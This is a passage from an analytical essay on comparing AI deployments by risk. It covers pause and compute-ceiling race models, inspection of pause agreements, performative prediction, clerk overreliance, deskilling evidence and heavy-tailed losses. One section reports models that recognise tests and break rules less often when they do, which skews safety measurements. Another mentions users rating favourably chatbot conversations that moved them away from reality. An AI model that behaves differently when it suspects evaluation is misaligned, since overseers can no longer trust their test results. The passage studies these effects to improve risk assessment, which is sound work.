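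If the race ends at the first arrival, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The increase comes from the follower. Its cumulative hazard, converted back from the probabilities, rises from 0.22 to roughly 2.5, while the leader's falls from 1.39 to about 1.05. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the models are most dangerous, and the follower, which has no ceiling, nearly catches up during the delay. Two very dangerous programmes then run at the same time, and the follower builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

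A pause at the start avoids this because both countries' models are still weak. The follower closes the gap in 12 months, but by then the leader has four times as much computing power and pulls away when it restarts.

The ranking of the last two rows also reverses depending on when the race ends. The pause is much safer than the tightest compute floor if the race ends at the first arrival (29 percent against 67), but much more dangerous if both countries run to completion (94 percent against 67). Under the pause, the follower is well short of completion when the leader arrives, so ending the race then prevents nearly all of the follower's danger. Under the compute floor, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, in month 47, so no later danger remains to be prevented.

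The choice between these two policies therefore depends on how likely it is that the first country to arrive can end the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. Gan describes this ability as an assumption, not a result of the model. On these figures, the pause is better if the chance that the first country has this ability is above about 42 percent.

The risk also depends heavily on the follower's safety research. If both countries run to completion but the follower does as much safety research as the leader does at full speed, the risk with the pause falls from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower instead keeps its own safety programme and adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent.

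In these simulations, Gan fixes the follower's research and safety programmes in advance, so it races regardless of what the leader does. The ceiling would look better if the follower slowed down when the leader did, and worse if it sped up. The inputs are also scenario judgements, as in Gan's work on pauses. The figures are good evidence that a policy's ranking can reverse when a rival is racing, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

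### Agreements that expire

In a separate model of an agreement to pause, Gan does let both countries choose. The payoffs below combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling AI and the cost of development.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without inspections both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

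Inspections can change this. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m a month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), the usual formula for at least one event. A country that is caught gets only the 1.0 from a race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of discovery reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

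That requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, but inspections reduce that gain by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The window w must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement, because their computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts after a year of pausing needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost.

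The payoffs are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The payoffs also assume milder risks than Gan's own scenario. With the scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Even with inspections, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a country that cheats to make cheating unprofitable on average, but at that rate a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

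Secret advances become easier during a pause even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same, and this direction of change matters more than the dates. A three-year mutual pause lowers the global risk to 2.3 percent if both countries keep to it and the race later ends at the first arrival. If there is no agreement and both countries race, the risk is 80 percent. Using either figure to rank a pause requires a judgement about whether the agreement will hold.

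### Systems that recognise a test

The AI system can also respond to its circumstances. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers normally assess a power network by listing its components and combining their failure rates. This doesn't work well for a modern AI system, which has no equivalent components and can fail in ways nobody has listed, for example by finding a way to meet its stated objective that its designers never considered. The paper compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate.

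Safety testers usually assume that a system behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests. In 2025, developers and outside testers reported that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. A model can do this without being conscious, by reacting to clues that testers leave behind, such as an obviously fictional company.

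Let q be the share of test runs that a model recognises, r its failure rate in those runs, and d its failure rate in all other runs and in real use. The test measures

q × r + (1 − q) × d.

Suppose one model recognises 80 percent of test runs, and fails in 0.1 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.48 percent. A second model fails 0.8 percent of the time whether or not it is in a test. The first model looks safer, but in real use it fails two and a half times as often. (All of these figures are invented.)

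A larger test makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 10,000 runs, the 95 percent interval for the first model is about 0.35 to 0.62 percent, which excludes its true rate of 2 percent. A new version that recognises 95 percent of test runs but is otherwise the same would be no safer in use, yet its measured rate would fall to about 0.2 percent.

Testers could discard the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. If the model mentions it in only half of the runs it recognises as tests, the measured rate rises from 0.48 to 0.73 percent. That is still below the second model's 0.8 percent, so the ranking remains wrong.

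The error is probably smaller for ordinary mistakes, since a model that misreads handwriting on a claim form will probably misread it in a test too. The error could also go the other way, since a system that treats a real computer network as part of an exercise might act more recklessly than if it knew the network was real.

### Ranking against a response

Cox proposes two-level optimisation as an alternative to the product formula. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best outcome under that response. A thief who responds in the best way succeeds 20 percent of the time against the uneven claims agent and 8 percent of the time against the even one, so the company should choose the even agent.

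A thief's best response also depends on what each route costs. Suppose an attempt with hidden instructions costs £50, and taking over a repair firm's account costs £2,500. Against the uneven agent, thieves will prefer the repair firm only if

0.20 × V − 2,500 > 0.01 × V − 50,

where V is the value of the stolen records. This is true if V is above about £12,900. If the records are worth less, thieves will keep using hidden instructions and succeed 1 percent of the time, and the uneven agent is the safer choice.

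The company probably won't know V exactly. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua explore adversarial risk analysis, a framework for decisions that involve intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. An analyst can put probabilities on what the attacker wants and calculate the attacker's choice in each case. If the company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that V is above £12,900, the expected attack success rate for the uneven agent is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 percent, slightly better than the even agent's 8 percent. The method gives the company a probability of each attack, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but derives it from the attacker's decision.

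If the company can't estimate the attacker's aims at all, it can rank the agents by their worst case. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists every set of probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the action with the smallest maximum expected loss. In their example with two targets, the defender protects both lightly. Expected deaths are then at most 144,000, compared with 342,000 if the defender protects only the easier target. However, if the attacker has learned nothing, protecting both results in 120,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000.

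A worst case is useful only if the list of possibilities is reasonably narrow. If the company allows for the possibility that each agent has an undiscovered route in that always works, both worst cases are 100 percent and the method can't rank the agents.

If a system may recognise when it is being tested, testers can approximate a worst case by instructing it to cause harm and measuring how often the safeguards stop it. The result depends much less on whether the system would have behaved well without that instruction, but it could still overstate how well the safeguards work if the system doesn't try as hard as it can.

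The company can also respond to attackers. Suppose it has a security team that can watch one route at a time and halves the success rate there. With the uneven agent, the team should always watch the repair firm's account, which lowers the worst case to 10 percent. With the even agent, always watching the same route doesn't help if thieves know which one it is, because they will use the other, where their success rate is still 8 percent. If the team picks a route at random each day, the success rate on both routes averages 6 percent and thieves gain nothing by switching.

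When no single response is clearly the most likely, the company can report a ranking for each one:

| Assumed response | Uneven agent | Even agent | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves keep their past mix of routes | 2.9% | 8% | Uneven |
| Half of attempts use the repair firm's account | 10.5% | 8% | Even |
| Every attempt uses the easier route | 20% | 8% | Even |
| The same, with the security team at work | 10% | 6% | Even |

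The report should also say that the ranking changes when 37 percent of attempts go through the repair firm. The company can then log failed attempts by route and watch for that share to rise. With only two serious attempts a year, it would be very slow to notice a switch from its own log, so it would do better to pool records with other insurers that use the same agent. Governments choosing between Gan's pause and the compute floor can't watch for a similar warning, because they wouldn't find out whether the first arrival ends the danger until after that arrival.

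## When use of the system changes its risk

A deployment's risk can change even if no thief or rival responds to it. Clerks who work with an agent every day get used to it, and mistakes it leaves in customer files become part of what it reads the next month. The risk of using the agent may double even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

### A pilot that favours the wrong agent

Suppose the insurance company wants an agent to draft letters to customers, and a leak happens when a letter goes out with somebody else's records in it. With the one-click agent, a clerk reads each draft and clicks to approve it. The two-step agent makes more mistakes, but the clerk keeps reading its drafts because they have to type in the customer's name and policy number before sending a letter. The one-click agent's hazard starts at 0.2 percent a month and grows by 5 percent a month as clerks come to rely on it,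 while the two-step agent's hazard stays at 0.4 percent. (All figures in this example are invented.)

If a hazard starts at h and grows steadily by a fraction g each month, the cumulative hazard after t months is

H = h × ((1 + g)^t − 1) / ln(1 + g).

| Month | Monthly hazard, one-click | Cumulative hazard, one-click | Cumulative hazard, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.36% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 24 | 0.65% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
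| 26 | 0.71% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| 36 | 1.16% | 19.6% | 14.4% |

The one-click agent looks safer in a 12-month pilot, and its monthly hazard is still below 0.4 percent in the last month. Its monthly hazard overtakes the two-step agent's in the fifteenth month, and its cumulative hazard does so near month 26. By month 36, the chance of at least one leak is 17.8 percent with the one-click agent and 13.4 percent with the two-step agent. If the company extended the pilot's average hazard to three years, it would expect a cumulative hazard of 9.8 percent for the one-click agent, half the true figure.

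The company probably won't notice the growth in its leak records, because the one-click agent has a 97 percent chance of finishing the pilot without a leak. Testing the agent again won't help either. Suppose it puts the wrong records in a letter in 2 percent of months, and clerks at first miss 10 percent of these letters, which gives the starting hazard of 0.2 percent. After three years the clerks miss 58 percent, but the agent's own error rate is still 2 percent. (The growth can't go on forever. Once clerks miss every bad letter, after about 47 months, the hazard stays at 2 percent a month.)

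If switching were free, the company would do best to use the one-click agent for 14 months and then change to the other. Its chance of a leak over three years would then be 12 percent, assuming that clerks who had stopped reading letters would start again.

Feedback can also lower a hazard, for example when staff learn an agent's weak points or safety knowledge grows. A short pilot then overestimates the agent's long-term risk.

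### Performative risk

Machine-learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it was about.

Developers usually judge a model by its average loss on a fixed set of data. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of a model θ on data D, and D(θ) for the data that appear once θ is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

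PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

If φ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a replacement θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's risk under present conditions, which the company can measure before it switches. The part in brackets is the change that the new model causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the first part "learning" and lowering the second "steering".

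The same split works for choosing how to run an agent. In another invented example, clerks can check half of the agent's letters, which costs £12,000 a month, or check none. Checking half of the letters catches half of the mistakes. Clerks who find a mistake also correct the customer file behind it, so fewer mistakes come up later. While clerks are checking, a month's mistakes would do £4,000 of damage if nobody caught them. After a period without checks, they would do £20,000.

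| Where the data come from | Monthly loss with no checks | Monthly loss with half checked |
|---|---|---|
| Months when clerks checked half | £4,000 | £14,000 |
| Months when nobody checked | £20,000 | £22,000 |

Based on the data it has while clerks are checking, the company would expect to save £10,000 a month by stopping the checks. But the performative risk of stopping is £4,000 + (£20,000 − £4,000), or £20,000 a month, so the company ends up £6,000 a month worse off.

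It won't discover this by repeating the same analysis. After it stops the checks, the estimated loss from its new data is £20,000 without checks and £22,000 with them, so it carries on without them. Retraining a model works the same way, because each round picks the model that would have done best on the latest data. The process can settle on a performatively stable model, which is the best one for the data its own use produces, without reaching the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk.

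Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a condition, proved by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, under which retraining is sure to settle on a single stable model. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ the least curvature of the loss as the model's parameters vary, and β the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of shift in the data. Retraining converges if

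ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one-half, ten rounds cut the distance to a thousandth or less. Developers would then see each version differ less from the last, which is reassuring about stability but tells them nothing about whether a very different model would do better.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why the optimal model is hard to identify. A developer can use data from a model's own deployment to check that it is stable. To show that it is optimal, the developer would need to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. The basic theory also assumes that a model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. Modelling clerks' growing reliance requires the extended version, in which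 the response also depends on the past.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts in the data that a deployment causes from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's area. It also gives two hospital examples that show why the choice of loss matters. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction correct. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, nurses may follow up and prevent it, which makes the prediction wrong. The first model could look better than the second if they are ranked by prediction error. A company that ranks deployments by risk should therefore use the harm itself as the loss.

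### Harms without a single cause

The same kind of feedback might operate across a whole society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. Decisive risks come from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, while accumulative risks come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

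Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, financial markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The hazard here is the rate of severe shocks multiplied by the chance that one causes permanent collapse, and earlier damage raises that chance. Suppose the chance of a severe shock stays at 2 percent a year, while the chance that it causes permanent collapse rises from 0.1 to 10 percent. The yearly hazard then rises a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities.

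One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for overlooking harms like this because safety checks concentrate on catastrophes and single bad outputs.

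Li and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from social media. In one study they cite, people who got positive feedback on posts expressing moral outrage were more likely to express outrage later. In another, social media use was associated with better mood for some teenagers, worse mood for others and little or no difference for the rest, so an average would have hidden the harm. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the feedback could be tighter with a chatbot, which writes a new answer to each objection and may remember earlier sessions.

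The direct evidence on chatbots is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. They also cite a four-week trial that compared types of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effect on any outcome it measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or unhappy.

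### Loss of skill

Some of the best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. Doctors then used it or worked unaided depending on the examination date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

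A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations from the trial. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth. The Polish researchers counted adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and cancers, while the Norwegian researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

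| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The 6-point drop in the Polish study has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Zhou warns that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a trend over time could explain the drop.

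In Norway, neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of skill might appear during use and fade afterwards. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors, since the interval for their odds ratio extends down to 0.76, equivalent to a fall in detection from 28 to about 23 percent.

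A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study was done at one centre by a team that included developers of the software. The doctors would also have gained experience over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

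Even a real loss of skill may not make the deployment harmful overall. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If the software raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, but using it lowers doctors' unaided rate by 6 points, patients are worse off only if doctors work without it in more than 57 percent of examinations. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so any loss of skill would be a net loss for them.

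Outside medicine, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percent on average. When people judged new items alone right after these discussions, their accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in week 4 than in week 0. But their unaided accuracy before the discussions didn't change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered both scores, so part of the decline may be a short-lived effect of having just had help, or boredom with the task.

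Short experiments do find such after-effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI help with arithmetic and reading after only 10 to 15 minutes of use did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), making AI help cheaper increased its use, and people who asked for help did worse later without it, though weaker players may have asked more often to begin with. The decline was more closely linked to how little reasoning people did for themselves than to how often they asked. Neither experiment shows whether the effect grows over months of daily use, stays the same or disappears overnight.

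### Weaker checking

The one-click agent's hazard depends on whether clerks who can still check its letters actually do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, participants checked less when the stakes seemed low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI. This is often sensible, but some participants realised only later that they had stopped checking properly. A clerk who sends hundreds of correct letters has good reason to become confident in the agent, so the rare bad letter is likely to arrive when the clerk is paying least attention.

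*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people become less able to oversee agents as they use them. It cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also cites an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users favourably rated conversations that had moved their beliefs or actions further from reality. A company therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its clerks are still checking the system's work.

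Researchers have only begun to follow overseers over time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant. A sample of eight is large enough to describe how such work changes, but far too small to estimate how often overseers miss a rare mistake. None of these results can be turned into a growth rate like the invented 5 percent a month, so a company would have to measure its own.

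### Whether accumulation can be tested

Critics of the accumulative hypothesis can object that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, which would make the idea useless for managing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and that it requires monitoring critical thresholds and early warning signs. This reply is weak until someone says where the thresholds are, because without them almost any series of bad events would fit the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh leaves that to later work and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

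Li and colleagues accept more of the objection. They agree that gradual harm leaves no single bad output to inspect, that people bring their own problems to a chatbot, and that researchers have to choose which outcome to measure and for how long. If somebody becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led to the use, or both. They argue that these difficulties call for better studies and aren't evidence that the harm is absent. They want studies to name the harmful outcome in advance, measure it before use begins and, where possible, vary one feature of the system at a time. They respond to the complaint that this would be slow and expensive by arguing that the amount of evidence should depend on the product, with much more required for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

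This answer works well for a single deployment, because a company can decide who gets the agent and when, but badly for society as a whole, because there is no second society without AI to compare with ours.

### Staged release

The insurance company can test for feedback by introducing the one-click agent in stages. It randomly assigns its offices to three groups and gives the agent to the first group at the start, the second after six months and the third after twelve. At month 12, all three groups work in the same season with the same version of the agent, but they have used it for different lengths of time.

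Leaks are too rare to compare, so the company measures the clerks' miss rate, which it thinks is changing. It plants letters with the wrong records among the drafts, counts how many the clerks approve, and stops those letters before they go out. If the miss rate rises from 10 to 18 percent over a year, as in the invented example, about 300 planted letters in each group give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first and last groups.

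| Offices | Months of use | Miss rate if reliance is the cause | Miss rate if the cause is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 12 | 18% | 18% |
| Second group | 6 | 13% | 18% |
| Third group | 0 | 10% | 18% |

A company that gave every office the agent on the same day would see 18 percent in either case and couldn't tell whether the cause was reliance or something else, such as a change in the letters that made mistakes harder to spot. The comparison can still fail if the groups affect each other. If all the offices share customer files, mistakes that the first group lets through will reach the third group's letters, and the difference between the groups will understate the feedback.

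The company should also follow the same clerks over time, because an office average that includes new staff can hide part of the decline. Suppose clerks who have used the agent for a year miss 18 percent of planted letters, but a third of the staff are new and miss 10 percent. The office average is then 15.3 percent. Results for individual clerks are much less reliable. In the Norwegian trial, three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring can become intrusive, so the company should collect only what the test needs and delete it afterwards.

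The company can test whether clerks are losing skill as well as attention by having some of them write letters without the agent for a week, once while they are using it regularly and again a month after they stop. A monitor such as CENTRY, which uses only an AI system's inputs and outputs, would not detect either loss.

Finally, the company needs to re-estimate the hazard on dates it sets in advance, because no single month will look alarming enough to prompt a review. Over three years, the one-click agent is the safer choice if its hazard grows by less than about 3.6 percent a month. With 300 planted letters at the start and 300 more at month 12, the company would estimate growth of 5 percent a month, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 8.7 percent. That interval includes 3.6 percent, so either agent could still be safer.

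Waiting for more evidence adds little risk at first. If growth really is 5 percent, staying with the one-click agent until month 18 adds about 0.15 percentage points of cumulative hazard compared with switching at the best moment, while staying until month 24 adds 1.1 points. With 1,000 planted letters at the start and at month 18, the interval would narrow to between 3.7 and 6.3 percent, which is just enough to justify switching to the two-step agent.

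## When losses, benefits or the horizon have no limit

With enough planted letters, the insurance company could establish which of its two letter-writing agents is safer. Collecting data can't settle every comparison, because an average may depend on outcomes too rare to appear in any dataset. The company can't leak more records than it holds, so its loss from a leak has a maximum. It is much harder to name a maximum for an agent that might spread malicious code to other companies' computers, or for a technology that might end civilisation.

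### Losses without a known maximum

Suppose two agents have equally frequent incidents. Each incident with the fixed-loss agent causes a loss of 7 units. Each incident with the Pareto agent causes a loss of at least 1 unit, and the chance that the loss exceeds x is x^(−1.1), which is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1. A loss above 10,000 is only about 13 times less likely than a loss above 1,000, so very large losses are rare but contribute a lot to the average.

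If the company counts every loss above a cap c as c, the Pareto agent's average loss is 11 − 10 × c^(−0.1).

| Cap | Chance that a loss exceeds the cap | Average loss, Pareto agent | Agent with the lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5.99 | Pareto |
| 1 million | 1 in 4 million | 8.49 | Fixed-loss |
| 1 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 9.74 | Fixed-loss |
| None | – | 11 | Fixed-loss |

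The ranking reverses at a cap of about 9,500. Past losses are a poor guide to the ranking. In half of all records of 1,000 losses, the largest loss is below about 745, and the average loss in those records is about 5.3. A company that relied on such a record would choose the Pareto agent.

*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) suggests truncating heavy-tailed distributions to a finite range and comparing increasingly close approximations. This works for these two agents because their order is the same for every cap above 9,500. But if the tail index were 1.01 and the other agent's fixed loss were 50, the order would not settle until the cap passed 10^29. At a tail index of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so two such agents tie even if one has incidents a thousand times as often.

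### Where the riskiness equations fail

The Aumann–Serrano index is the R that solves E[e^(−g/R)] = 1, where g is a month's gain or loss. A loss of x has a weight of e^(x/R) in this average, which grows exponentially with x. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, their probability falls only as a power of x. The average is then infinite for every R, so the equation has no solution.

Xu (2014), in *Investment under Duality Risk Measure*, extends the index by taking the largest α for which E[e^(−αg)] is at most 1 and setting R = 1/α. This also covers some gambles with thinner tails. In one of Xu's examples, the average stays below 1 until α reaches 3 and is infinite beyond that. It never returns to 1, but the extended index is 1/3. For Pareto losses, the largest such α is zero, so the index is infinite and all agents with these losses tie. (Schulze (2014), in *Existence and computation of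 the Aumann–Serrano index of riskiness and its extension*, also extends the index to all gambles.)

Xu proves that the capped index approaches the uncapped one as the cap on a gamble's outcomes rises. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit in 99 percent of months and, in the rest, has a loss drawn from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1.

| Cap on losses | Average monthly gain | Aumann–Serrano index |
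|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 144 |
| 1 million | 0.91 | 129,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.89 | 117 million |
| None | 0.88 | Infinite |

The average gain hardly changes, but the index is always between a ninth and a sixth of the cap, so it mostly depends on which cap the company chooses.

An infinite index also fails to distinguish between agents with different chances of ruin. With losses this heavy-tailed, the chance of ever exhausting a large reserve w is roughly 0.11 × w^(−0.1), or nearly 3 percent for a reserve of a million and 1.4 percent for a billion. A reserve a thousand times larger therefore only halves the risk. An agent with half as many incidents would have about half the chance of ruin at either reserve, but its index would still be infinite.

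Other measures are designed for heavy tails. *Asymptotic behaviour of ruin probabilities in a general discrete risk model* (2013) uses the moment index, the power s at which the average of the loss raised to s becomes infinite. A smaller moment index means a heavier tail. *A comparison method for heavy-tailed random variables* (Lehtomaa, 2013) replaces this number with a function that describes how fast the tail decays. The moment index can distinguish a tail index of 1.1 from one of 1.5, but it does not depend on how often losses occur, so an agent with one incident a century can score the same as one with an incident every day.

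The Foster–Hart measure of a gamble g is the number R that solves E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0. The logarithm is undefined for a loss greater than R, so no R works if losses have no maximum. *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (Riedel and Hellmann, 2018) shows that the equation also has no solution for many gambles whose losses have a maximum. In its main example, every outcome between a loss of 100 and a gain of 200 is equally likely. The average logarithm is ln 3 − 1, or about 0.099, at R = 100, and it stays above zero for every larger R.

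The Foster–Hart values of discrete approximations to this gamble approach 100, the maximum loss, as the grid of outcomes gets finer. Riedel and Hellmann therefore use the maximum loss as the riskiness whenever the equation has no solution. An even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200 has the same maximum loss but a Foster–Hart value of 200, because the worst outcome happens half the time.

The extension keeps the guarantee against bankruptcy, but it assigns the same riskiness to some obviously different gambles. If the outcomes are spread evenly from a loss of 100 to a gain of b, the riskiness is 100 for every b above about 172. A gamble that can gain up to 1,000 is therefore rated as risky as one that can gain at most 200. The extended measure can also be inconsistent over time, since two gambles that are certain to have equal riskiness next month can have different riskiness today.

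### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that unlimited losses can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He uses climate change as his main example of a catastrophe whose possible size people can't bound.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the distribution itself is uncertain. If future economic growth follows a bell curve with an unknown spread, and people estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, the tails of their forecast fall as a power instead of exponentially. More observations make the tails thinner but never as thin as a bell curve's. The second assumption is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

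As an invented example, suppose the chance that consumption falls by a factor of e^x or more is 1/x³, and the curvature of utility is 2, so that after such a fall an extra unit of consumption is worth e^(2x) times as much as it is now. At x = 5, the chance is 0.8 percent and the extra unit is worth about 22,000 times as much, so their product is 176. At x = 10, the product is 485,000, and it keeps growing as x rises. The expected value of carrying one unit of consumption into the future is therefore infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to carry that unit forward.

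A minimum level of consumption would make the answer finite but heavily dependent on that minimum. Weitzman argues that prior knowledge can't bound the damage narrowly enough. In the version published in 2009, he adds that this kind of uncertainty can easily matter more than the discount rate.

Nordhaus (2010) says the result holds "under limited conditions" on uncertainty and risk aversion. The condition on utility is especially doubtful. Taken literally, it implies that people would pay nearly all their income to remove a minute chance of losing everything, yet no society spends anything like that on deflecting asteroids. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, the infinity disappears. The economist Robert Pindyck points out that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, depending on how likely the bad outcomes are.

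Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular form he gave them. The simpler idea, which is easier to defend, is that even when every figure is finite, an average loss can depend mainly on an assumption about the tail that cannot be checked against any data, as it does for the Pareto agent.

### Rules that add up

Since both riskiness indices can fail, a company might look for a rule that gives every deployment a finite value. Mathematicians have worked out which rules are possible if the rule must be both monotone and additive:

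- If one gamble first-order dominates another, a monotone rule values it at least as highly.
- An additive rule gives the sum of two independent gambles the sum of their separate values.

Of the two properties, the median has only monotonicity and the variance has only additivity. Additivity lets the insurance company value its claims agent and its letter-writing agent separately, or each month separately, and add the results.

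If outcomes are bounded, the company has many such rules to choose from. One is the certain amount that a company with a fixed risk tolerance T would accept in place of the gamble:

value = −T × log E[e^(−g/T)].

The Aumann–Serrano index is the tolerance at which this value is zero. At a tolerance of 10, the narrow claims agent from the earlier example is worth 0.31 a month and the broad one 0.09, although the broad agent has the higher average gain. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that every monotone additive rule for bounded gambles is a weighted average of such values, including the risk-seeking versions, the mean, the worst outcome and the best outcome.

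The choice narrows quickly when the rule also has to cover gambles with heavier tails.

| Gambles that the rule must cover | Monotone additive rules |
|---|---|
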